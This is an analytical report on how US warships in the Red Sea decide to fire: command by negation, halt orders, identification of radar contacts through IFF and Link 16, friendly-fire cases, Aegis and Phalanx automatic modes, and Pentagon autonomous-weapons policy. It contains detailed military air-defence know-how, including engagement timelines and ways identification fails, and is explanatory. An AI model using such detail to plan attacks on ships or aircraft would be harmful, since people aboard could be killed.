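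These strikes were more controversial than shooting down a drone. After the attacks of mid-December 2023, a writer in Lawfare had argued that self-defence called for naval attacks on Houthi forces in Yemen. Henderson (2024), in *US and UK Military Strikes in Yemen and the Jus ad Bellum*, found that the self-defence argument looked straightforward at first but was unclear on closer analysis. One difficulty is that a strike ashore comes between attacks, so its defenders have to show that it prevents further attacks and does not merely punish past ones. The argument also depends on whose ships the Houthis were attacking.

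The United States also reads the law unusually broadly. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Iranian Spy Ships*, the United States considers any illegal use of force an "armed attack" that a state may resist. Many other governments and lawyers would require a more serious use of force.

CENTCOM's public language hid the difference between the two kinds of decision. On 26 February 2024 its forces destroyed three unmanned boats and two mobile cruise missiles that were ready for launch in Yemen, as well as a drone over the Red Sea. CENTCOM's *Feb. 26 Red Sea Update* (2024) describes all six as an imminent threat and their destruction as self-defence. This fits the standing rules, under which "imminent" need not mean immediate. But striking a launcher takes more judgement than shooting down a drone that a crew can watch approach, because somebody has to find the launcher, confirm what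 it is and consider who else is nearby. CENTCOM did not say who approved the strikes, but mobile launchers can leave within minutes, so the White House probably did not approve each one.

In early 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order airstrikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields, according to SOFX's *Trump Administration Expands Military Strike Authority as Houthi Attacks Escalate* (2025), which cites a source quoted by CBS News. Commanders had previously needed several layers of approval for their targets. The directive also widened the range of people they could target and reduced the executive branch's role in approving operations. Supporters expected faster action against groups such as the Houthis, while critics expected more intelligence failures and civilian deaths.

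Operation Rough Rider began about two weeks after that report. The timing suggests that the directive helped make such an intense campaign possible, but the public account has too little detail to show how commanders used it. Nothing in that account concerns ships under attack, whose captains already had permission to shoot down an incoming missile.

### The commander who watches

The admiral of a strike group assigns each kind of warfare to a named senior officer. The air and missile defence commander, usually the captain of the group's cruiser, directs air defence for the whole group and oversees the captains defending their ships.

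The U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986) describes the fleet after Vietnam, when admirals focused on striking targets ashore and informally left much of the defence against submarines and ships to the carrier. The carrier's captain was busy with flight operations, so junior officers tracked both threats with little senior guidance.

The air and missile defence commander has a staff to help. *Enhancing Naval Combat Readiness* (Kowalcyk and Rogers, 2025) describes specialists from the Navy's radar aircraft squadrons who join the cruiser and can stand watch as the force's air defence coordinators. Kowalcyk did this aboard USS Philippine Sea with the Eisenhower group in the Red Sea, where the cruiser's team also worked with CENTCOM's regional air defence. Rogers helped bring 18 US and allied ships into another group's air defence during operations in the Pacific. A commander with that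 many ships cannot examine every contact on every captain's screen.

The commander can control the ships in two main ways. Under the stricter one, which US joint doctrine in *JP 3-01* calls centralised control, a unit must ask permission to engage each track and does not fire if it gets no answer. Under decentralised control, the higher commander monitors the units and steps in only when necessary, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two units from firing at the same target. The Navy calls this command by negation, meaning that subordinates act on their own judgement unless the superior monitoring them forbids it.

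A broken radio therefore prevents a shot under centralised control but allows one under command by negation. If a unit loses all contact with its headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the existing rules and the last orders received.

Under the doctrine, who may decide to fire also depends on the target. In the joint publication's example, short-range air defence units may decide for themselves whether to engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile units may do the same for ballistic missiles. The decision to engage an enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector air defence commander, who is responsible for part of a region, or with someone higher. The passage is mainly about land forces, and the Red Sea orders may have differed. If they followed the same pattern, a ship's permission to fire depended on what its crew thought the contact was, so a crew that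 mistook a friendly jet for a cruise missile would also think it could fire without asking.

Weapons control orders let the commander tighten or loosen the rules for firing across the whole force at once. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The joint publication treats self-defence as part of every weapons control procedure, so even under "weapons hold" a captain may shoot at a missile that is about to hit the ship.

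### The orders that halt an engagement

Several orders can stop a shot, and they do different things to a missile that has already left the ship:

| Order | What the crew does | Missile already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Cease engagement | Drops one target and prepares for another | Continues to the target |
| Cease fire | Stops firing, or does not start, but keeps tracking | Continues to the target |
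| Hold fire | Stops firing at the target as an emergency | The crew tries to stop or destroy it |

Sailors also use "break engage" for breaking off an engagement against a particular track, which is close to the formal meaning of "cease engagement".

The names are easy to confuse. "Cease fire" lets a missile already in flight continue, though a civilian would expect it to be the strongest order. "Hold fire" is an emergency stop, while "weapons hold" is a setting that may last for days. An officer who realises that the ship has fired at a friendly aircraft has seconds to choose the right words.

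The wider radio vocabulary separates identifying a contact from permission to fire on it. In ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a manual shared by the US armed services, "bandit" means a contact positively identified as an enemy, but the word does not authorize anyone to engage it. "Bittersweet" warns that friendly forces may be about to fire on their own side or on a neutral, but somebody still has to order the ship to stop.

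Two other calls show when a watching commander could intervene. "Birds affirm" means that a ship is prepared to engage a target with its missiles, and "birds away" means that it has launched them. A commander who objects between the two calls can stop the shot before any missile is launched. After "birds away", only a "hold fire" order can save the target.

If a captain disagrees with a commander's order to hold fire, the dispute will usually be about the facts rather than the captain's right of self-defence. The commander is telling the captain that the contact is friendly. If that is true, there is no hostile act and no right to fire. A captain who is certain that the commander is wrong can still shoot, but under Navy Regulations does so on his or her own responsibility and must report the departure from orders immediately.

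### What a veto needs

Under command by negation, the ship loses no time if the superior agrees, but stopping a shot takes almost as long as asking permission would have. Suppose a commander needs five seconds to notice a mistaken launch, five to check the track and three to speak, and the crew needs two more to act. These fairly generous assumptions add up to 15 seconds. In that time, an interceptor averaging Mach 2 would reach an aircraft that was 14 km away at launch and approaching at 250 m/s. If the aircraft was any closer, the order would come too late.

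The commander has more time to object if the ship announces its intention before firing. Against a lone drone, this might be several minutes. Against a ballistic missile detected 80 km away, the crew has to launch within about 12 seconds to leave time for a second launch, which is too short for a 15-second veto. This matters less because a crew is unlikely to mistake a friendly aircraft for something falling at Mach 5. The danger is greater with contacts that fly like a cruise missile or a drone, since these could be friendly aircraft.

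A veto also has to reach the ship. Bailey, Evans and Timmerman (2025) imagine a strike group whose air and missile defence commander loses a protected satellite voice circuit. Immediately afterwards, a destroyer detects an enemy aircraft's radar, and seconds later there are signs of a missile launch. The force may have only minutes to respond. The captains can still defend themselves, but a commander who sees one of them making a mistake must find another circuit or type a message, which may go unread.

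The cruiser's captain is usually the air and missile defence commander, who may be watching when a destroyer fires and would normally be the one to object. When the cruiser itself fires, that same officer is responsible for the shot, and the next person above is the admiral on the carrier. No halt order stopped the first missile that USS Gettysburg fired at a US fighter in December 2024.

Someone in the same room can object most quickly because they don't need a radio. The Navy expects watchstanders to speak up when they see an error and to press the point, a duty it calls forceful backup. A sailor at the next console can interrupt in a second or two if they have noticed something wrong and the officer is willing to listen.

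Finally, the commander and the ship have to be looking at the same contact. The joint publication warns that units on a data network may not all see the same identity information, because their equipment handles messages differently and their displays vary. One ship might show a returning jet as friendly while another shows it as unknown. A commander who notices the discrepancy has a reason to call "hold fire". But if the wrong identity has spread across the network, everyone sees the jet as hostile, and the commander has no reason to object.

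## How a crew decides what a radar contact is

A captain's permission to fire often depends on the identity assigned to a radar track. NATO's *AJP-3.3.5*, the alliance's doctrine for controlling airspace, lists four identities: friendly, neutral, hostile and unknown. An officer with identification authority assigns them using criteria the force commander has approved. A different officer may hold the authority to fire. The criteria for the Red Sea are secret. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), a US manual, covers the identification of aircraft, but some of its appendices are on a classified network.

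The general methods for identifying a radar contact are public. A friendly aircraft can identify itself by answering a coded question or by reporting its position over a data network. If it does neither, the crew may still recognise it using sensors, for instance from the signals its radar gives off. It can also show that it is friendly by flying at an agreed height and speed along an agreed route.

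A former destroyer captain gave Ziezulewicz the example of an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying towards the carrier at 340 knots. He would first think it was an F/A-18, and he expected the ship's other systems to confirm this quickly. If the contact is 60 km from the carrier, it will arrive in a little under six minutes.

### From a radar return to a track

A single radar return shows only that something reflected the signal. The combat system links repeated returns into a track and calculates its speed, height and heading. Sand, waves and rain also reflect radar, and in the Red Sea the system sometimes links these unwanted returns, called clutter, into a track.

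The captain said that watchstanders regularly struggled with "leaders", long lines on the display that look like something racing towards the ship at 780 knots and then suddenly disappear. That speed is about 400 metres per second, a third faster than the C-802 cruise missile. The simplest way to recognise a leader is to wait for it to disappear, but a real missile at that speed would reach the ship about a minute after crossing the radar horizon.

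Aegis filters out some of the clutter, and operators adjust the settings for the heat, the atmosphere and the amount of sand in the air. Filtering too little fills the display with false contacts, but operators who filter too much, or get used to dismissing leaders, may miss a missile. The air can also bend radar waves, which Filipoff notes can make a genuine target appear to change direction. A captain may treat an apparent turn towards the ship as a sign of hostile intent.

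The contact at 10,000 feet has kept a steady course over many sweeps of the radar, so it is probably a real aircraft.

### Speed, height and course

At 340 knots, the contact is much faster than a Samad-3 drone, which reaches about 135 knots, and much slower than a C-802 missile, which flies at about 580. It is also too high to be a sea-skimming missile. But speed and height become less useful for identifying a friendly jet as it returns to the carrier. While it is still fast and descending toward the ship, it can resemble a cruise missile. It then slows to roughly 140 knots to land, which is close to the drone's top speed.

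Crews can also misread the numbers. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the American Homefront Project (2025), the people watching the display thought the climbing airliner was an F-14 fighter descending to attack. The Navy then paid for research into decisions under stress. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced teams in simulated battles mixed up climbing and descending, and approaching and receding. The teams also confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, so they could attach a correct reading to the wrong aircraft. As one remedy, the researchers tried putting an arrow beside each track to show whether its height was rising or falling, so that crews didn't have to remember the last reading.

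### The coded question

The crew can also use the ship's IFF equipment to send the contact a coded signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The combat system then has to match the reply to the right track. NATO's current IFF standard is Mode 5, which replaced Mode 4.

A valid reply is strong evidence that the contact is friendly, because an enemy would need the codes to imitate it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the contact is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, just as a missile doesn't. In 2003 a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado whose transponder had failed to identify it, killing both crew (New Lines Magazine, *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, 2026). The US drone that a German frigate fired at in February 2024 was not sending a transponder signal either.

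The fault can also be on the ship, where the aircraft's crew cannot detect it. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's IFF had several intermittent faults, and the sailors on watch during the shootdown did not know it wasn't working.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an identification failure began with the aircraft or with the unit trying to identify it. After Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15s in March 2026, New Lines Magazine asked whether all three aircraft had failed to reply or whether the crew or software receiving the replies had failed to recognise them. The second explanation seems more likely, because three transponders breaking down separately within minutes would be an odd coincidence.

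A reply can also come from the wrong aircraft. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes how an operator on Vincennes mishandled the control that selects where to send the IFF signal. The reply came from an Iranian military aircraft on the runway at Bandar Abbas, in a code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. The equipment worked, but the reply gave the crew a false reason to think the airliner was a fighter.

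Mode 5 includes a last challenge before firing, called lethal interrogation. NATO allows it only as a safeguard against friendly fire and says it must not be used in deciding what a contact is. The doctrine doesn't give a reason, but a crew that relied on this challenge might start treating silence as proof of an enemy.

### Link 16 and the shared picture

An F/A-18 also reports its own position and identity over Link 16. If that position matches an unknown contact on the ship's radar, the combat system can label the track friendly even without an IFF reply. The label may be missing if the aircraft or the ship drops off the network, or if the reported position doesn't match the radar track.

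Having both Mode 5 and Link 16 helps only if they don't fail together. The Indian research centre CAPSS (2026) points out that everyone involved in the Gettysburg shootdown had both.

The network also carries tracks from other ships' and aircraft's radars, so displays can show different positions and headings for the same contact, as well as different identities. *Navy Interoperability*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, describes a hypothetical but common case in which one display shows a single jet as two aircraft. This is dangerous because the friendly label may stay with only one of the tracks, so the other looks like a second aircraft that isn't responding to identification queries.

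CNA's analysts find these errors by recording each crew's displays during an exercise and comparing the recordings with GPS data from the aircraft. The comparison can identify the faulty equipment afterwards, but it can't help a crew during an attack.

Ships can also share raw radar measurements before each one turns them into tracks, so that all of them can build the same track from the same data. *From NTDS to JADC2* (2026) presents this as a solution to double tracks. The Navy's system for doing this is the Cooperative Engagement Capability, but field tests showed that it depended strongly on atmospheric conditions, according to Filipoff.

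When crews disagree about a track, one of them can force an identity onto it through Link 16, the former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz. This lets a commander with better information correct a destroyer's mistake within seconds. But if the commander is wrong, the forced identity can replace a correct one across the network.

### A closer look from the air

If there is time, the strike group can send a fighter to investigate. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded the Eisenhower's strike group late in its deployment, explained in SOFREP's *Red Sea Navy Commander Details "Air-to-Air" Kills of Houthi Drone Attacks* that Aegis covers a wide area and passes a track to the fighter. The fighter then points its own radar at that one contact, like looking through a "soda straw". This works for a slow drone, but a cruise missile that has just come over the horizon would usually hit before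 a fighter could help.

Fighter crews can make mistakes too. A US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed* (2026).

The carrier's E-2D Hawkeye, an aircraft with a large radar, flies high enough to detect low-flying contacts beyond a ship's horizon, and it may have tracked the unknown contact since the contact took off. A track that began at the carrier is very good evidence that the contact is friendly, as long as the track is unbroken. When two aircraft fly close together, the radar may merge them into one contact, and it may be unclear which is which after they separate. If the Hawkeye's radar breaks down, the ships lose their view beyond the horizon unless another aircraft can replace it.

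According to Kowalcyk and Rogers, the Hawkeye officers on the air defence commander's staff typically have more than ten years' experience with the aircraft, so they should know these limits well.

### Agreed routes and voice checks

Planners can also set procedures for returning aircraft. For land-based aircraft joining a naval force, NATO doctrine describes an approach corridor that starts at an agreed gate and leads towards the ships. Carrier aircraft have their own return procedures. If the contact at 10,000 feet enters at the right place, height and speed, the crew has a reason to think it is friendly even if the electronics have failed.

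Identifying friendly aircraft depends on the crew knowing the plan for their flights. In Sicily in 1943, US transport planes carrying paratroopers flew along a corridor that the Navy had promised was safe and showed the correct amber lights. But some units were never told, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), and two days of air attacks had conditioned the gunners to shoot on sight. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that in 2024, members of Gettysburg's watch team did not understand the plan for aircraft leaving and returning to the force.

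An enemy can also learn a route that stays the same for too long. NATO recommends set heights and routes for drones to help air defenders tell friendly ones from hostile ones, but it warns planners to give an enemy as little as possible to exploit.

The simplest check is to ask the pilot. The sailor who checks aircraft in and out by voice radio can ask the pilot for a position, or request a turn and watch whether the track turns too. If it does, the contact is very likely the aircraft on the radio. But the check takes time, and it works only if the pilot hears the call, the ship hears the answer and the operator matches the call sign to the right track. A busy radio circuit can prevent any of these.

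### "Hook and look"

To identify an unfamiliar contact, the tactical action officer "hooks" it, or selects it on the display, and puts all this evidence together. Officers call this a "hook and look". For the contact at 10,000 feet, the tactical action officer checks its movement, asks for an IFF reply, and looks for a Link 16 report or a matching flight plan.

The captain who gave the example explained how a drone can undo this work. If it appears at the same bearing and range as the friendly jet but at a lower altitude, the watchstanders or the radar system may "swap tracks". Even if the crew had identified both correctly, the drone could then get the jet's friendly label, and the jet could be labelled unknown or even hostile.

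Crews therefore train to check and interrogate again. The captain said this was hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and harder still with missiles and drones among them. If each check takes ten seconds, going through 15 aircraft takes two and a half minutes, and by the end the first jet checked, flying at 340 knots, has travelled another 26 km.

People also tend to stick with their first idea of what a contact is. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) summarised studies of US Navy personnel who had worked in air defence on Aegis ships for an average of three and a half years. It listed 18 kinds of evidence, but participants typically used only six to 13. The most important were the contact's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its height, whether it was near an airline route, and its radar emissions.

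Participants started with a guess about the type of aircraft and compared the evidence with what they expected of that type. The researchers found no sign that conflicting evidence made participants switch to another type. In about 36% of the cases where evidence conflicted, participants explained how it could fit their original guess. A single unexpected reading could still change how threatening they thought the aircraft was. In the researchers' model, for example, a speed of 250 knots near a coast added 0.2 to a threat rating on a scale of one to seven, while 500 knots added 1.8.

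Morrison and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated battles, where some teams kept their first threat assessment throughout, whatever they learned later. Both sets of studies are more than 20 years old and the displays have changed since, but there is little reason to think that people now respond differently to pressure. The first guess for the contact at 10,000 feet is a friendly jet, but after an hour of missile attacks, a watch team might start by assuming it is a missile and look for reasons why it is flying so high.

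A team that has worked together for months may be better at catching such errors, because its members know who tends to be right and how to interrupt each other. That makes turnover between training and deployment more harmful. The former destroyer captain worried that inexperienced watchstanders and frequent equipment failures could make things go wrong quickly, and he thought luck had played a large part in the Navy's record.

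That captain was watching from a distance, however, and the ships' record was good. In January 2025, two weeks after Gettysburg had shot down the F/A-18, retired surface warfare officer Bradley Martin told Ziezulewicz that the ships had fought far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50 years. He said they had mostly handled them correctly.

### Why a hidden IFF fault matters

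If a contact has given no IFF reply and sent no position report, the chance that it is hostile depends on how often friendly aircraft also lack a friendly label, or "tag".

Let N be the number of friendly aircraft in the air, and f the probability that any one of them is untagged. On average, N × f friendly aircraft will then have no tag. If M missiles are inbound and none of them has a tag, the chance that an untagged contact is hostile is:

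chance of hostile = M / (M + N × f)

Over many similar attacks, this is the share of all untagged contacts that would turn out to be missiles. The table uses ten friendly aircraft, and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Probability that a friendly aircraft is untagged (f) | Average number of untagged friendly aircraft | Chance of hostile, one missile | Chance of hostile, five missiles |
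|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 33% |

With one missile inbound and equipment that fails to tag 1% of friendly aircraft, a crew that treats an untagged contact as hostile will be right about 91% of the time. If a fault raises the failure rate to 30%, the crew will be wrong 75% of the time. An untagged contact looks the same on the display in both cases, so a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still be 91% sure the contact is hostile.

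A partial fault may be more dangerous than a complete one. Somebody would probably notice if every friendly aircraft lost its tag at once, but if only three out of ten lost theirs, the other seven would make the system appear to be working.

The formula leaves out all other evidence, such as height, which can change the answer a lot. Suppose a height of 10,000 feet is 20 times as common among friendly jets as among missiles. With one missile inbound, the chance that the untagged contact is hostile then falls from 91% to 33% if the equipment is working properly, and from 25% to about 2% if it has the fault. The height reading should make any crew hesitate, but only a crew that knows about the fault will know how strong the case for holding fire is.

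Liebhaber and Feher cite an earlier recommendation, based on interviews with air defence officers, that displays should show how common certain events are. A crew can also make a rough estimate by counting friendly aircraft. If the carrier has ten aircraft in the air and only seven have tags, three of the untagged contacts ought to be friendly.

The formula depends on a correct count of the friendly aircraft still in the air. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. That belief sets N to zero, so if even one missile is inbound, the formula gives a 100% chance that an untagged contact is hostile, however unreliable the IFF is.

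## What was left to automatic modes

A US captain can let the ship's combat system fire by itself, and can choose different settings for the missiles and the gun. The Navy has not said publicly which settings its ships used in the Red Sea. Captains' accounts suggest people ordered the missile launches. No public account gives the setting of the Phalanx gun that USS Gravely fired at a cruise missile about a mile away in January 2024.

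### The settings on Aegis

Aegis automates several steps before anyone decides to fire. Its radar automatically detects and tracks contacts and can follow more than 100 at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The system also matches contacts to weapons. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, paraphrased its recommendations for Navy Times as "this thing over here is a problem, you need to shoot it."

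What happens next depends on the setting. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, treats manual operation as the basic mode and semi-automatic and automatic operation as alternates. In outline, they work like this:

| Setting | What a person does | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Chooses the target and orders the shot | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Consents to a shot that the system proposes | No shot |
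| Automatic | Watches, and stops the system if it is wrong | The system fires |

The automatic setting makes most sense against the attack Aegis was designed to defeat. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan described that Cold War threat as a large number of Soviet anti-ship cruise missiles reaching a strike group almost simultaneously. An officer approving each shot could not keep up. Suppose seven sea-skimming missiles cross the radar horizon together and each decision takes ten seconds. To intercept them 5 km from the ship, the crew must launch within about 65 seconds, so the seventh launch, at 70 seconds, would be too late.

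In automatic mode, Aegis fires according to preset rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine". According to the same specification, crews enter these rules by hand to adjust and select the system's automated reactions. The real rules are secret, but an invented one shows why they are hard to write. A captain might approve automatic fire at any contact that is closing on the ship at more than 400 knots, below 2,000 feet, and not identified as friendly. A C-802 cruise missile, at about 580 knots, would meet these conditions. A friendly F/A-18 approaching at low altitude would also meet them at 420 knots, though not at 340, if it had not been identified as friendly.

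Raising the threshold to 500 knots would spare the jet and still catch the missile. No speed threshold works as well for drones, because a Samad-3 flies about as fast as a jet coming in to land. Adding conditions protects more friendly aircraft but also lets more weapons through.

Responsibility for the criteria follows the same chain as permission to fire. Washington and the regional commander set limits through the rules of engagement. The captain approves the ship's criteria within those limits, and the watch team enters them. As with a battle order, the captain cannot use a preset rule to delegate authority that the captain does not have.

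### The settings on Phalanx

Phalanx gives the crew a simpler choice. They can let it fire automatically when a contact's speed and course match its criteria, or set it to find and track the target but wait for an operator to press a button before firing. The designers built much of the logic into the gun, so the captain mainly decides when to allow automatic fire.

A captain has good reason to treat the gun and the missiles differently. An automatic gun endangers only aircraft that come very close to the ship, and pilots can usually stay away. A ship firing Standard missiles automatically could hit a friendly aircraft tens of miles away. There is also less time for a person to decide whether to fire the gun. Martin said that crews do not want to rely on Phalanx because "the response time is minimal", although he considered it very effective when needed.

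### What is known of the settings in the Red Sea

The captains who have spoken publicly, including Smith of USS Mason and Robertson of USS Carney, describe people deciding to fire. Neither man described his ship launching a missile without an order.

The captains' accounts cover only a small part of the campaign. By January 2025, US forces had shot down 480 Houthi drones in 15 months, and the Houthis had attacked US warships 170 times and merchant ships 140 times, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). Captains also tend to talk about their own part in interviews. A captain could truthfully describe deciding to fire at a ballistic missile even if the ship's gun was in automatic mode at the time.

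The pattern of the attacks makes human control of the missiles more plausible. In the first months, ships mostly had to shoot down one or two targets at a time, according to CENTCOM statements that Ziezulewicz reviewed, far fewer than in the Soviet raids that Druggan described. When a crew faces one missile, automatic fire saves a few seconds but removes the last chance to notice a mistake, and those seconds aren't worth that risk when friendly aircraft are nearby. The case for automatic fire would have been stronger during a larger raid.

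The Navy's silence about the firing mode is not evidence for either setting, because it would presumably have withheld the mode whichever it was using. By early February 2024, it had confirmed only one of the weapons its destroyers were using against Houthi attacks, the SM-2, and it refused to say how many missiles of each type its ships carried.

Officials do discuss the equipment's general capability. DefenseScoop (2023) reported in the month the Red Sea attacks began that Deputy Defence Secretary Kathleen Hicks had cited Aegis destroyers and Phalanx as examples of autonomy the department had used for decades. Her remark confirms that ships can operate autonomously, but it does not show how any crew set its weapons.

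### USS Gravely on 30 January 2024

On 30 January 2024 a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. CNN reported the incident the next day. A senior defence official then confirmed it to Ziezulewicz but would not say why the crew had needed the gun, when a destroyer carries several weapons with a much longer range.

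Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, suggested possible reasons. If the missile was skimming the sea, the crew may not have seen it until it was well inside the maximum range of the Standard missiles. Gravely might also have fired its five-inch gun and missed. It was unclear whether the ship was carrying Evolved Sea Sparrow missiles, which have a much longer range than Phalanx, or whether the crew had fired any.

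The official denied that the Houthis had become more sophisticated. If the official is right, the most likely explanation is late detection or a failed earlier shot. Both could easily have happened, since a crew that detects a missile late has almost no time for a second shot if the first fails.

At an assumed 280 m/s, a missile one nautical mile away hits the ship in 6.6 seconds. To destroy the missile at that distance, the gun has to fire before it gets there, because the rounds take time to reach it. The table below assumes that the rounds average 1,000 m/s and destroy the missile at exactly one nautical mile, and that an operator needs two seconds to see a prompt and press a button.

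| Event | Missile's distance | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the radar horizon | 25 km | 89 s |
| Operator sees the prompt | 2.9 km | 10.5 s |
| Gun fires the rounds that hit | 2.4 km | 8.5 s |
| Missile breaks up | 1.85 km | 6.6 s |

An operator with two seconds can do little more than press the button. Even one identification check, such as asking a pilot to turn, takes longer than that. The operator has only the gun's own radar to go on and no time to ask anyone for more information. If consent were required at this point, a person would authorise the shot, but the gun's system would still select the target. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a similar view, that someone who reflexively approves a system's proposed strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force."

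That nominal consent also delays firing, and the missile flies another 560 metres in two seconds. If the operator hesitates for six seconds longer, the gun fires when the missile is less than 700 metres away, and debris may hit the ship even if the rounds destroy the missile.

Supervising the Phalanx gun in automatic mode is hard because it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 150 in the two seconds an operator needs to react to a mistake. To be useful, operators therefore have to intervene earlier, for instance by taking the gun out of automatic mode before a helicopter approaches.

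Gravely's crew may still have made a decision about this missile. If they saw it at 25 km, they had more than 80 seconds before the gun destroyed it. They could have identified it, fired other weapons at it, and decided that Phalanx should shoot if those failed. Pressing a button at the end would then have carried out that decision. If the missile appeared only at the last moment, they made no such decision, and the important choice was how they had set the gun beforehand.

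Officials do not appear to have said which mode the gun was in. The short time makes automatic fire somewhat more likely, since the designers intended that mode for this kind of emergency. But a crew that had tracked the missile for a minute could have fired by hand, so the distance alone does not show which mode the crew used.

### Changing the system between attacks

A captain's trust in Aegis depended partly on people ashore, who kept changing how the system worked. After Carney's first engagement in October 2023, the Navy's surface warfare tactics centre set up a round-the-clock watch to advise ships. As the attacks became less frequent, the centre switched to weekly meetings with crews, strike group leaders and fleet commanders.

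Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who led the centre, described the process in a Navy Times article. After each engagement, the ships and aircraft sent a "storyboard" of events from their own perspective, along with their radar and combat system recordings. Specialists from the Navy, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis with the Navy, then studied the data. They told the ship at once about new Houthi behaviour, better tactics and better ways to set up its equipment. Meanwhile, the Navy's weapons office and Lockheed Martin looked for faults or weaknesses that a software change could fix.

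Crews could change settings within hours. In November 2024, the Houthis attacked USS Stockdale as it passed through the Bab al-Mandab. Vice Admiral Cooper, who was aboard, said that in the six to nine hours before the passage, the crew used information from San Diego at least three times to adjust its radar or tactics. Robertson described similar help on Carney. In *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*, Fabey reports that Robertson said even the difference between morning and evening could affect Aegis, and that analysts used the ship's live data to help the crew match the system to the conditions.

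The full cycle took days. A ship needed about 48 hours after an engagement to send in its material, and the Navy used the loop 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). Ships received tactical and software updates over the air. Marks said the Navy could now release small changes to Aegis without waiting for the next major version. Some of these changes helped ships counter drones. The Abraham Lincoln strike group tested software changes during training before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East.

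These updates probably made the ships safer overall, and Marks spoke of "a significant increase in capability", though he would not say what had changed. The updates also made a captain's experience with the system a less reliable guide to its later behaviour. Marks gave the example of adjusting the radar to look for the speeds of Houthi weapons rather than those of Chinese or Russian missiles. A radar set to keep slow contacts will probably show more clutter as well as more drones. An officer who has learned that slow tracks are usually false needs to know that the setting has changed.

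The risk is greater if the ship is using automatic rules. A rule the captain approved last month applies to the tracks the radar and software produce today. If an update lets the system track a kind of object it used to filter out, that object may meet the rule's criteria even though the rule hasn't changed. The crew would have to review its rules after each update to know what they cover.

Frequent changes also put pressure on testing. US policy requires the military to retest a weapon system's software after changes to make sure that critical safety features still work, and to run separate tests on any new operating mode. The Lincoln group's trials show that at least some changes were checked at sea, but not how thorough the checks were or whether every urgent update had one. Tests of some Aegis versions in the 2024 fiscal year still found problems with hardware reliability and software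 stability in the displays and the main radar, according to *Aegis Modernization Program*, by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

Analysts ashore affected the decision to fire by changing what the captain saw and how well the weapons worked, but they had no say in the decision itself. Cooper also praised Maven, a Pentagon data tool that uses AI and combines information from many sensors, but he described it as an aid to understanding the situation and making decisions. Captains still need their own plans for failures. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the US Naval War College, told Defense One that a good captain already knows what to do "when the missile doesn't come out of the box."

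### The US policy on autonomous weapons

US policy allows a ship to fire automatically in its own defence. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last replaced in January 2023. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones mistakenly said that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy had no such requirement.

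The Department of Defense's current *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon by who selects the target. In a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the target, though the system may find, track and rank contacts and time the shot. Once activated, an autonomous system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is an operator-supervised autonomous system if an operator can also step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

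Aegis therefore counts as semi-autonomous in manual or semi-automatic mode and as operator-supervised in automatic mode. Under the directive, a captain who approves the criteria has not thereby selected the targets. An operator may select a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class or type of target, such as anything closing at more than 400 knots.

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. This applies even if the weapon also has a semi-autonomous mode. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend platforms with people aboard, on several conditions. The system must be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, and it may select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. The defence may be onboard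 or networked, so a weapon on one ship may protect another.

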